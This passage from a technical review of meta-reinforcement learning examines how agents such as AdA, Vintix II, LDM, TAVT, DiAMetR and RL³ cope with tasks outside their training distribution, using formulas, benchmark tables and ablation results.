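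XLand-MiniGrid (Nikulin et al., 2023) moves rule-based tasks of this kind into a grid world that takes far less computation to simulate, so groups without DeepMind's resources can experiment with the number and type of training rules.

### Hand-written tasks

Bauer and colleagues also wrote 30 single-player tasks themselves, meant to be intuitive to people and to require different kinds of behaviour. In one, two hidden rules destroy anything the agent lifts, so it has to push objects instead, although nearly all training tasks require lifting. A pool of 100 people played the same 30 tasks after practising on 23 other tasks. The median score rose with the number of episodes for both AdA and the human players, and AdA's rose at about the same rate or faster.

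This is a harder test than the 1,000 generated tasks, but it's unclear how many of the 30 tasks lie outside the training distribution. They use the same shapes, colours and types of rule as the generator, which could have produced some of their games by chance. A filter excluded only games that were in the training set, so many of the 30 may be unusual new samples from the same distribution.

A few tasks are more clearly outside the training distribution. In Small Workstation, the player has to trigger five different rules, while the generator's chains have at most four. AdA solved the version in which it could read all the rules, and the human players did not. Bauer and colleagues think the humans struggled with the fine control the task required, because the objects sit on a high plateau and are easy to knock off. AdA therefore succeeded beyond its trained range, but by only one rule and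 without having to discover the rules.

AdA failed at Spacer Tool, which people could solve. Two objects must come together, but touching or lifting them destroys them, so the player has to push them with a third object. Situations like this are extremely rare in XLand. AdA also failed at Transform to Transport, where the player must turn a fragile object into something safe to carry and then turn it back.

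To test whether AdA could learn from a demonstration, Bauer and colleagues let a demonstrator act in the first episode while AdA received the observations. A copy of AdA that had trained further on the hand-written tasks demonstrated all 30 tasks, and a person also demonstrated six of them. On some navigation tasks, AdA then did almost as well as possible from the second episode. The copy failed at Spacer Tool and Transform to Transport, and the person's demonstrations of these two tasks didn't help AdA either.

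This suggests a missing skill more than a failure to work out the task. The evidence is not conclusive, because AdA had never trained with demonstrations. It could copy solutions that used one or two rules, but it tended to remember only part of a longer one. The copy may also have failed after further training because it never stumbled on the solution and so got no reward to learn from, as in Xiong and colleagues' navigation task.

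Broad training also left AdA with at least one unhelpful habit. Two tasks had the same layout, but one required it to find a black cube on the left and the other a yellow cube on the right. When it had few episodes, AdA scored lower on the yellow-cube task and tended to walk to the black cube. Bauer and colleagues suspect that training had biased it towards black cubes or objects on its left. A demonstration corrected the mistake. The error was a mild case of the failure that worried Hubinger and colleagues, since AdA could navigate well but headed for the wrong object.

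### Learning from experts in ten domains

XLand's tasks all share one body and one set of physical laws. In *VINTIX II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) instead trained a single 928-million-parameter transformer on 209 tasks from ten domains, including driving, robot arms, walking robots, and heating and cooling buildings. They held out another 46 tasks for testing.

Vintix II learns from recorded data. For each training task, Polubarov and colleagues had an expert agent, the demonstrator, act with varying amounts of noise, which produced good and bad behaviour. They labelled every state with the action the demonstrator would have chosen. The transformer receives a context $C$ of states, actions and rewards from one task, along with a new state $s$, and learns to produce the demonstrator's action. The order of the entries in the context doesn't matter, as with PEARL's encoder.

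If the transformer learned this perfectly, its actions would follow

$$\pi(a\mid s,C)=\sum_{M}P(M\mid s,C)\,\pi^{*}_{M}(a\mid s),$$

where the sum runs over the training tasks and $\pi^*_M$ is the demonstrator's policy for task $M$. This is a belief over training tasks, so the argument from Bayes' rule applies again. A held-out task has no term in the sum. The ideal agent can succeed on it only if some mixture of the demonstrators' policies for the training tasks happens to suit it. A real network may do better or worse than this ideal, because it can blend what it learned in ways that the formula doesn't describe.

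Polubarov and colleagues tested the agent with 2,500 steps of demonstrator data from the test task, and also from a cold start, where it began with an empty context and gathered its own experience. They report scores on a scale where 0% is random behaviour and 100% is the demonstrator's return.

| Domain | Training tasks | Held-out tasks, with demonstrations | Held-out tasks, cold start |
|---|---|---|---|
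| ControlGym (control problems) | 9 | 100% | About the same |
| MetaDrive (driving) | 17 | 102% | About the same |
| SinerGym (building energy) | 22 | 92% | About the same |
| CityLearn (energy management) | 20 | 78% | About the same |
| Bi-DexHands (two robot hands) | 15 | 17% above the first Vintix | Lower |
| Meta-World, ML45 split | 45 | 63% above the first Vintix | Lower |

In the other four domains, the cold start also did about as well as the demonstrations.

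The number of training tasks in a domain doesn't predict these results. The agent matched its demonstrator on the held-out tasks in ControlGym, which had the fewest training tasks of the ten domains, but fell short from a cold start in Meta-World, which had the most. The similarity of the held-out tasks to the training tasks is a more plausible explanation, although the domains also differ in difficulty. Meta-World's ML45 split holds out whole families of tasks, while the held-out MuJoCo robots are versions of the training robots with different parameters.

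The agent may not need to learn much from the test task where a cold start does as well as 2,500 steps of expert data. Increasing the demonstrations from 500 to 4,000 steps improved the score only in Meta-World, SinerGym and Industrial-Benchmark. In most of the other domains, the high scores probably come largely from skills that carry over unchanged. But the agent does use its context in some way. As Polubarov and colleagues added demonstrator data, its distribution over actions narrowed from a wide spread to a few sharp peaks, as one would expect if its belief were becoming more certain.

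On Meta-World's 45 training families with new goal positions, the agent reached 85% from a cold start. On the five held-out families, it did noticeably worse from a cold start than with demonstrations. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that agents of this type still have limited ability to explore at test time. These percentages measure return, which an agent can earn for partial progress, so they aren't comparable with the success rates of RL² or METTA. Each domain's score is also an interquartile mean, which can hide a complete failure on one of five tasks.

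Vintix II is not directly comparable to agents trained by reward, because its demonstrators supplied the correct action for every state. Agents trained by reward have to discover good behaviour themselves, and they often fail, as RL² did with 50 bandit arms and V-MPO did in Alchemy. Polubarov and colleagues therefore left RL² and Amago out of their comparison.

The new version's lead over the first Vintix doesn't isolate the effect of more varied training tasks either, because it had about three times as much data, a different training objective, and a different way of generating actions. It still can't work in a new domain, because each group of tasks with its own type of observations and actions needs its own input and output networks.

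### Do 45 families teach more than ten?

Meta-World is well suited to measuring breadth across task families because agents train on ten families in ML10 and 45 in ML45. The published results conflict. In the 2021 revision of the benchmark, MAML and PEARL scored eight to nine points higher on ML45's test families than on ML10's, while RL² scored slightly lower. McLean and colleagues found that MAML had about the same success on ML10, ML45 and ML25, an intermediate set with 25 training families. For ML25, they chose 12 families that a multi-task agent trained on all 50 had solved and 13 that it had not.

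*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* reports that more diverse training environments improved test performance, though entirely new environments remained hard for every method. Its agent infers a latent representation of the task from recorded transitions, which it learns by predicting several steps ahead and using a contrastive objective to separate the representations of different tasks.

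ML10 and ML45 have different test families, so neither McLean and colleagues nor the offline study isolated the effect of breadth. But both used these two sets, so the difficulty of the test families alone can't explain why their results disagree.

The source of the training data is a more likely explanation, although neither study tested this. In the offline study, a separate agent first trained on each task and recorded 1,000 attempts, ranging from random to near-expert. Each added family therefore brought more data, usually including successful attempts. MAML has to discover how to solve each family while learning all the others, and it can't learn much that is useful elsewhere from a family it never learns to solve. In the 2021 revision of Meta-World, it succeeded only 40.7% of the time on the ML45 training families.

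Network size may also matter. McLean and colleagues found that a multi-task agent did worse as the number of task families grew, and they attribute this to the network having too little capacity. MAML could have the same problem, and the difficulty of learning more families would then roughly cancel out the benefit of training on them. AdA's results fit this explanation, because its larger transformer gained more from the larger task pool.

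### Inside the boundary and beyond it

One of AdA's experiments widened the range of trial lengths used in training and also tested agents on trials longer than those they had trained on. Agents trained on trials of up to six episodes kept improving through 13 episodes, about twice their training limit, and then stopped improving. When Bauer and colleagues raised the limit to 24 episodes, the agents did much better in later episodes, even without a longer memory. A longer memory helped further, but only for agents trained on the longer trials.

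Here, more varied training extended the range of trial lengths the agents could handle, and their ability carried over to trials somewhat longer than those in training, but only up to a point. A longer trial is a mild change, however, because the task stays the same.

There is good evidence that training on more varied tasks widens the range of task changes an agent can handle. Lee and Chung's oracles handled goals in the middle of the grid once they had trained on them, and Xiong and colleagues restored most of RL²'s and variBAD's performance by continuing meta-training on the new range. The benefit can extend far beyond the training tasks when tasks consist of reusable parts, as in XLand. An agent trained there on a few million combinations can adapt to new ones from a space of 10⁴⁰, many of which a person would see as new problems.

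The evidence that more varied training improves performance on tasks still outside the distribution is much weaker. AdA could handle chains one rule longer than those in its training, but it could not use an object as a tool when training had almost never required it. On Meta-World's held-out families, published success rates changed by less than ten percentage points in either direction when the number of training families rose from ten to 45, and the test sets also differed. Until a study widens the training distribution while keeping the same test tasks outside it, the safest assumption is that more varied training widens the range of tasks familiar to an agent, which still has about as much difficulty outside that range.

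## Which changes in training reduce the loss, and what do they show about its cause?

Training on more varied tasks requires someone to supply them. It takes less effort to make new training tasks from existing ones, or to give the agent information that depends less on its training tasks.

These methods also help test why agents fail. An agent may encode new tasks wrongly, in which case better encodings should help without any change to the policy's training. The policy may also never have trained on the encodings that new tasks produce, and then practice on imaginary tasks should help even if the encodings stay the same. Most methods change both the encodings and the policy's training, so researchers can often learn more about the cause from ablations, in which they remove one part of a method and measure how much performance drops, than from overall scores.

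### Mixing real tasks into imaginary ones

Latent Dynamics Mixture (LDM), the agent that Lee and Chung tested on the grid, has two separate networks: an ordinary RL² policy, which chooses all the actions, and a task model made of variBAD's encoder and decoder. The task model learns to represent each training task as a latent and to predict its rewards. It is used only to generate tasks for training the policy.

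Sixteen copies of the agent train in parallel, usually 14 on real tasks and two on imaginary ones.

1. Each of the 14 copies draws a real training task, and the encoder turns its experience so far into a latent $m_t^{(i)}$.
2. The program mixes these latents with random weights, which stay fixed for the whole trial.
3. The other two copies act in a real environment, but receive the rewards that the decoder predicts from a mixed latent.
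4. The policy learns from all 16 copies, while the task model learns only from the real tasks.

With $n$ real tasks, the mixed latent is

$$\hat m_t=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,m_t^{(i)},\qquad (\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n)\sim\beta\,\mathrm{Dirichlet}(1,\dots,1)-\frac{\beta-1}{n}.$$

The Dirichlet distribution used here gives $n$ non-negative numbers that add up to 1, with every combination equally likely. The weights $\alpha_i$ also add up to 1 for any $\beta$, but they can be negative when $\beta$ is above 1.

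Suppose there are two training tasks, with target speeds of 1 and 3 metres per second, and that blending their latents blends the speeds in the same proportion. The weight on the faster task is $\alpha=\beta u-(\beta-1)/2$, where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the imaginary target speed is $1+2\alpha$. With $\beta=1$, $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, so the imaginary speeds lie between 1 and 3, which is interpolation. With $\beta=2$, $\alpha$ lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so the imaginary speeds lie between 0 and 4. Half of them are outside the range of the training speeds, which is extrapolation.

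The effect of $\beta$ changes when there are many tasks, because averaging pulls the mixture towards the middle. For goals spread evenly around a starting point, the typical (root-mean-square) distance of a mixed goal from the start, as a share of the real goals' distance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\beta^2}{n+1}-\frac{\beta^2-1}{n}}.$$

With 14 tasks, this is 37% for $\beta=1$ and 56% for $\beta=2$. Lee and Chung had this problem when the ant had to reach goals between an inner disc and an outer ring. With $\beta=1$, most imaginary goals landed near the start, so they used $\beta=2$, even though the test was interpolation. So a $\beta$ above 1 does not guarantee that an agent practises beyond its trained range.

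One LDM experiment tested extrapolation by moving the outermost training cells of the grid inwards, so that some test goals lay outside them. LDM did best on the test goals between training cells when $\beta$ was 1 or 1.5. Raising $\beta$ to 2.5 improved returns on the outer goals but lowered them on the inner ones. A designer who doesn't know whether test tasks will fall between the training tasks or outside them therefore can't choose the best value in advance.

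### Why the decoder must lose some of its inputs

Mixed latents are useless if the decoder ignores them. On the grid, the decoder ignored them until Lee and Chung used dropout to randomly hide its cell input. They never hid the latent, so a mixed latent can produce reward in cells where no training task had any.

Lee and Chung tested four dropout rates on the grid. Without dropout, training on imaginary tasks barely improved on RL². Test returns rose with the dropout rate but fell at 90%, where the decoder had too little information to learn from. They used 70% for the main grid test.

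The LDM paper also tested dropout without imaginary tasks. RL² has no decoder, so dropout hid part of the policy's input instead, and training became unstable. In variBAD, dropout hid part of the decoder's input, as in LDM, but variBAD's policy uses the same encoding as the decoder, and the change seems to have disturbed the policy. An LDM with one shared encoder had similar trouble. Dropout alone therefore did not replace training on imaginary tasks, but the unstable training weakens this evidence. It would be stronger if a stably trained agent had encoded new tasks well and its policy had still failed on them.

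LDM's performance also depends on what it mixes. Lee and Chung tested a comparison agent, based on an earlier method called Mixreg, that applied the same weights directly to states and rewards. It did better than RL² but worse than LDM on the grid, and worse than RL² on the locomotion problems. The locomotion result may be due to the fact that blending two robots' joint angles and speeds can produce values that don't match any movement a robot can make.

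### How much LDM gains over RL² and variBAD

On the three locomotion problems with a gap in the trained range, LDM had higher test returns than both RL² and variBAD. Some of that gain may be unrelated to unfamiliar tasks, because Lee and Chung found that LDM also beat RL² on the training tasks. On the ant problem with four training directions, RL² gradually got worse at those directions and often ended up behaving the same way for all four. Training on imaginary directions between them probably helped LDM's policy distinguish the real ones.

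On the half-cheetah, LDM's test return started above RL²'s but declined as the real tasks came to dominate the policy's updates. With only two of the 16 copies on imaginary tasks, the return soon fell to RL²'s level. With five, the agent had difficulty learning the real tasks, so Lee and Chung chose four.

Kim and colleagues report less favourable results on Meta-World. They ran LDM and variBAD from the same code, so theirs is the fairest comparison of the two methods.

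| LDM's success rate minus variBAD's | Reach | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| Interpolation | +0.05 | −0.06 |
| Extrapolation | −0.03 | +0.07 |

Each difference is about as large as its standard error or smaller, so imaginary tasks had no measurable benefit here. LDM beat RL² by 0.34 when pushing to goals outside the trained region, but variBAD beat RL² by 0.27 without imaginary tasks, and RL² ran on different code.

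LDM assumes that test tasks differ from training tasks only in their rewards, and that some mixture of training latents can describe them. A goal between two trained goals fits this assumption well, but a lever does not if the agent has trained only on drawers and doors.

### Arranging latents by the distance between tasks

Mixing works best when the latents lie in a sensible order. If the latent for 2 metres per second is not near the line between those for 1 and 3, a mixture of the two may describe a task that makes no sense. Task-Aware Virtual Training (TAVT), by Kim and colleagues, therefore trains the encoder to place tasks according to how much they differ. It measures the distance between tasks $M_i$ and $M_j$ as

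$$d(M_i,M_j)=\mathbb E_{(s,a)}\Big[\,|R_i(s,a)-R_j(s,a)|+\eta\,W_2\big(P_i(\cdot\mid s,a),P_j(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big].$$

The average is over recorded states and actions. The Wasserstein distance $W_2$ measures how far apart the two tasks' predicted next states are, and $\eta$ sets its weight relative to the reward. Training pushes the distance between two latents towards $d$.

With target speeds of 1 and 3 metres per second again, and a reward equal to minus the error, a robot moving at 4 metres per second earns −3 in one task and −1 in the other, a difference of 2. At 2 metres per second it earns −1 in both, so the difference is 0. Averaged over many speeds, $d$ grows with the gap between the targets, which tends to order the latents by target speed. The agent has no access to the true rewards and physics, so a decoder estimates them.

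TAVT then generates experience for its imaginary tasks:

1. It mixes the latents of two or three training tasks with LDM's formula, always with $\beta=2$.
2. It takes recorded states and actions from a real task, and the decoder predicts a reward and a next state for each from the mixed latent.
3. The encoder encodes this generated experience, and a penalty keeps the result close to the mixed latent that produced it.
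4. A further network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated transitions from real ones, and the decoder learns to make them harder to tell apart.

The penalty in step 3 addresses a fault Kim and colleagues found in earlier methods. When they encoded the generated experience without it, the new latent was often far from the original, so the policy would have practised on one task labelled as another.

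Mixing only three tasks at a time also makes $\beta=2$ go further than it does in LDM. By the formula above, the imaginary goals with $\beta=2$ are on average as far from the start as the real ones. They would be 71% as far with $\beta=1$ and 135% as far with $\beta=3$. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' observation that an ant exploring with mixed latents stayed near the inner region with $\beta=1$ and went beyond the goal area with $\beta=3$. Setting $\beta=2$ also gave the best test returns on ant goals, half-cheetah speeds and walker masses. All three tests required interpolation, so they don't show which value would suit extrapolation.

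### What TAVT's ablations cost

Kim and colleagues tested TAVT with parts removed on two of its interpolation problems, the half-cheetah with new target speeds and the walker with new masses. They plot the returns without giving numerical values, and report that each change made performance significantly worse.

| Version of TAVT | Encoding | Practice on imaginary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No imaginary tasks | Still arranged by task distance | None |
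| No generation losses (steps 3 and 4) | Still arranged by task distance | Yes, with less accurate transitions |
| Latents from exploration data no longer matched to those from stored data | Less stable | Yes, with less accurate transitions |
| Only prediction and dropout, as in LDM | Not arranged by task distance | Yes, with less accurate transitions |

The version without imaginary tasks is the most useful for judging the policy, because its encoder still learned to arrange the tasks by distance. Its lower return suggests that good encodings are not enough. The last version kept the imaginary tasks but lost the better encodings, and its return fell too, which suggests that the encodings also matter. But its generated transitions differed more from those of the real test tasks, so practising on inaccurate tasks may have made the policy worse.

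When the physics changes, TAVT uses the blend described earlier of the predicted next state $\hat s'$ and the recorded one $s'$, which Kim and colleagues call state regularization:

$$\hat s'_{\text{reg}}=\epsilon\,\hat s'+(1-\epsilon)\,s'.$$

On the walker, using the full prediction ($\epsilon=1$) caused more overestimation than using a 10% share ($\epsilon=0.1$), which worked best. The method therefore assumes that a new body moves much like the training bodies. It also shares LDM's assumption that a mixture of latents can describe the new task.

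TAVT also explores differently from PEARL, the agent it builds on. It acts on mixed latents and draws a new one every 20 steps in the locomotion problems, whereas PEARL keeps one random latent for a whole episode. When Kim and colleagues redrew the latent every 5 steps, the ant hardly left its starting area, and when they redrew it every 200 steps, the ant went far but in few directions. Better exploration gives the encoder more informative experience, so some of TAVT's gain may come from exploration rather than from a better encoder or a better-prepared policy.

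The gains over PEARL on Meta-World were large even without any shift.

| TAVT's success rate minus PEARL's | Reach | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| Interpolation | +0.44 | +0.19 |
| Extrapolation | +0.51 | +0.37 |

TAVT improved on PEARL as much on familiar goals as on goals outside the trained region. PEARL had not learned the standard problems well, and it ran on different code, so the table shows that TAVT is a better agent overall but is not good evidence that it fixes a specific weakness on out-of-distribution tasks. TAVT's own success rates are better evidence of that, since they stayed at 0.92 or above in all six tests. This robustness requires slower training, more memory and many settings.

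### Training against the worst nearby distribution

LDM and TAVT mix tasks at random. DiAMetR, the agent that Ajay and colleagues tested on goals beyond a training disc, looks for imaginary tasks on which the policy does badly. It trains a series of RL² policies, each against an adversary that may change the training distribution by a limited amount $\epsilon$:

$$\max_\theta\;\min_{q\,:\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb E_{z\sim q}\big[\text{return of policy }\theta\text{ on task }z\big].$$

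Here $p$ is the distribution of training latents and $q$ is the distribution the adversary chooses. A decoder turns each latent $z$ into a reward function or a set of physical rules. Training alternates between the policy and the adversary. With $\epsilon=0$ the adversary cannot change the distribution, so the result is an ordinary RL² agent. Larger values of $\epsilon$ produce policies for larger shifts.

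The KL divergence made Liu's bound infinite whenever test tasks lay outside the training distribution. DiAMetR avoids this because it measures the divergence between Gaussian distributions of latents, which give every latent a nonzero probability density. If $p$ is a standard Gaussian, an adversary with $\epsilon=0.5$ can move the mean by one standard deviation, and one with $\epsilon=2$ can move it by two.

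A latent far from the training latents must still decode to a sensible task. Ajay and colleagues ensured this by building the form of the reward into the decoder. The decoder outputs a point in space, and the predicted reward falls with distance from it, so moving the point outwards produces a valid goal beyond the disc. DiAMetR did worse on the shifted tests when its decoder lacked this structure. For changed physics, the decoder is instead built on the assumption that each task adds a constant push to the robot's movement, as wind does. DiAMetR's extrapolation therefore depends on the designer knowing how new tasks may differ, though not by how much.

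A policy trained for large shifts spends time searching distant places, which hurts its performance when the goals are near. DiAMetR therefore keeps all its policies and chooses among them at test time with Thompson sampling, a method for multi-armed bandit problems. It maintains a distribution over each policy's average return, draws one value from each distribution, runs the policy with the highest draw for one trial, and updates that policy's distribution with the result. On point and wheeled robots, this worked better than fixing a medium $\epsilon$ in advance, and a large fixed $\epsilon$ did poorly when the shift was small.

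DiAMetR took about 30,000 steps to choose a policy on the point robot (250 trials of two 60-step episodes). The chosen policy could then solve a new task from the same test distribution after one episode of exploration. An ordinary RL agent needed more than a million steps, even after pretraining on the training tasks. DiAMetR therefore relies on having many test tasks with the same shift, which an agent that meets a single unfamiliar task does not have.

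DiAMetR's policies all start from RL², so RL² is its natural baseline. DiAMetR's advantage over RL² on goals outside the disc depended on how its policies divided up the possible tasks. The variant whose policies specialised in different distances succeeded almost every time on narrow rings of goals, but it did no better than RL² when the test goals filled a whole disc that included the training area.

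In the earlier paper *Model-Based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained an agent, AdMRL, on virtual tasks with varying rewards, which an adversary selected. Lee and Chung point out that AdMRL assumes the designer already knows the space of possible rewards and its parameters, whereas LDM learns its task space from experience. If the tasks are target speeds, for example, the designer must specify their range in advance. If that range is 0 to 10, it already includes a test speed of 3, and AdMRL mainly helps by finding the speeds that need the most practice.

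### Adding ordinary value estimates to RL²

Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein (2023), in *RL³*, leave the training tasks alone and change what the agent receives. During each trial, their agent runs a second, ordinary RL algorithm on its own experience:

1. From the transitions so far, the algorithm estimates the average reward $\hat R_t$ of each action in each state, and the probabilities $\hat P_t$ of the next states.
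2. It uses these estimates to plan, calculating a value for each action:

$$Q_t(s,a)=\hat R_t(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P_t(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q_t(s',a').$$

3. The RL² network receives the values of all actions in the current state, and how often the agent has tried each one there, along with its usual inputs.

The estimates carry over between episodes and reset with each new task. The calculation doesn't depend on the training distribution. On Lee and Chung's grid, for example, an agent that happened to reach a goal in a test cell would record the reward, and planning would assign high values to the actions leading back there, even though no training task had a goal in that cell. The estimates would help less before the first reward. The counts would show where the agent had been, but the network would still need to have learned to explore elsewhere.

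Bhatia and colleagues compared RL³ with a transformer version of RL² on five-armed bandits, random tasks with ten states and five actions, and grids. In the grids, the agent had to find a goal among obstacles, slippery wet tiles and dangerous tiles. Each score is the total reward over a trial, averaged over 1,000 test tasks.

| Test | Steps per trial | RL² | RL³ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits, as in training | 500 | 392.1 | 393.2 | 1.1 |
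| Bandits, new mix of odds | 500 | 430.2 | 434.9 | 4.7 |
| Random tasks, as in training | 500 | 927.8 | 926.9 | −0.9 |
| Random tasks, rewards without noise | 500 | 772.8 | 775.9 | 3.1 |
| Random tasks, twice the trained length | 1,000 | 1,871.8 | 1,916.8 | 45.0 |
| 13 × 13 grid, as in training | 350 | 584 | 902 | 318 |
| Grid with more obstacles | 350 | 384 | 691 | 307 |
| Grid with no slipping on dry tiles | 350 | 960 | 1,574 | 614 |
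| Grid with more wet tiles | 350 | 513 | 826 | 313 |
| Grid with more dangerous tiles | 350 | 283 | 647 | 364 |
| Grid with the goal in a corner | 350 | 319 | 508 | 189 |

On shifted bandits and random tasks of the trained length, the gains are little more than one standard error of the difference, which is too small to rule out chance. The bandit shift is also mild. Success probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so the agent encounters mostly familiar arms in different proportions.

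The advantage of RL³, which uses value estimates, over RL² became clear when Bhatia and colleagues doubled the length of the random tasks without retraining. Value estimates improve as experience accumulates, while a transformer has to process an ever longer history. On grids from the training distribution, RL³'s advantage was 106 points on an 11 × 11 grid with 250 steps and 318 points on a larger grid with 350 steps. Grid size also changed, so the increase can't all be attributed to the longer trial. The value estimates were also more useful when actions had predictable effects. Removing the slipping on dry tiles raised RL³'s score by 672 points and RL²'s by 376.

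RL³ already led RL² by 318 points on grids like those in training, so the grid results do not show that it handles a shift better. On the four shifted grids where scores fell, RL² lost 209 points on average and RL³ lost 234. RL³'s losses are smaller as percentages, but percentages mean little here because the scores combine rewards and penalties, which makes their zero point arbitrary.

Bhatia and colleagues also tried coarser value estimates that treated each pair of neighbouring tiles as one. This version scored higher than the full version with the goal in a corner (645 compared with 508) but lower on the training distribution (831 compared with 902). It added 10% to RL²'s computing time, whereas the full version doubled it. Coarse estimates may make the method usable on larger problems, but the published version still needs a list of separate states, so it could not run on the locomotion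 robots. RL³ relies on few assumptions about how test tasks relate to training tasks, beyond shared states and actions and enough time in the trial for the estimates to become accurate.

### Faulty encoding or an untrained policy?

*Learning Task-Aware Abstract Representations for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* attributes the loss to encoders, which it describes as prone to overfitting the training environments. It replaces the usual encoding with an abstract representation of the state that also includes information about the task.

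TAVT provides some support for this view. Its return fell when prediction and dropout replaced its arrangement of tasks by distance, even though the policy still practised on imaginary tasks. Its orderly latents on new goals are weaker evidence, because the published plots of Meta-World latents may show better encodings than the agents had in the tests of success rates. Kim and colleagues used 500 training tasks for the plots to get a stable picture, ten times as many as in those tests.

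RL³'s gains are consistent with a different kind of encoding problem. RL² had trouble summarising long experience even on familiar grids, and adding action values as a ready-made summary helped. But action values also indicate what to do, so they help the policy as well as the encoder. RL³ also gained about as much on familiar tasks as on unfamiliar ones, so its results are little help in explaining what goes wrong specifically on unfamiliar tasks.

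TAVT's version without imaginary tasks gives better evidence than LDM does that the loss arises because the policy wasn't trained for the test tasks. Lee and Chung argued that the policy fails because the latents for test goals were well placed, but those latents come from the task model, which plays no part in choosing LDM's actions. The policy has its own encoder, which was also trained on the imaginary tasks. LDM's gains could therefore come from better task inference, better actions or both. The same is true of DiAMetR, whose policies are also RL² networks.

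In DiAMetR's problems, though, the agent initially fails because it doesn't search far enough, not because it misreads its experience. The only reward is at the goal, so an agent that never leaves the training disc has no reward to misread. Training on imaginary goals that are further away teaches it to search further. TAVT's ablation is less clear-cut, because removing the imaginary tasks may also have weakened the agent's exploration and its encoder.

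The most direct evidence that an untrained policy causes the loss is still Mendonca and colleagues' reversed-joint experiment, where the policy improved by practising on the adapted model's predictions. Together with TAVT's ablation, this makes an untrained policy the better-supported cause when speed, mass or joint direction changes. Faulty encoding probably adds to the loss, at least on the two problems where Kim and colleagues tested it, but no result here cleanly separates its direct effect from the effect of the poorer practice tasks it produces.
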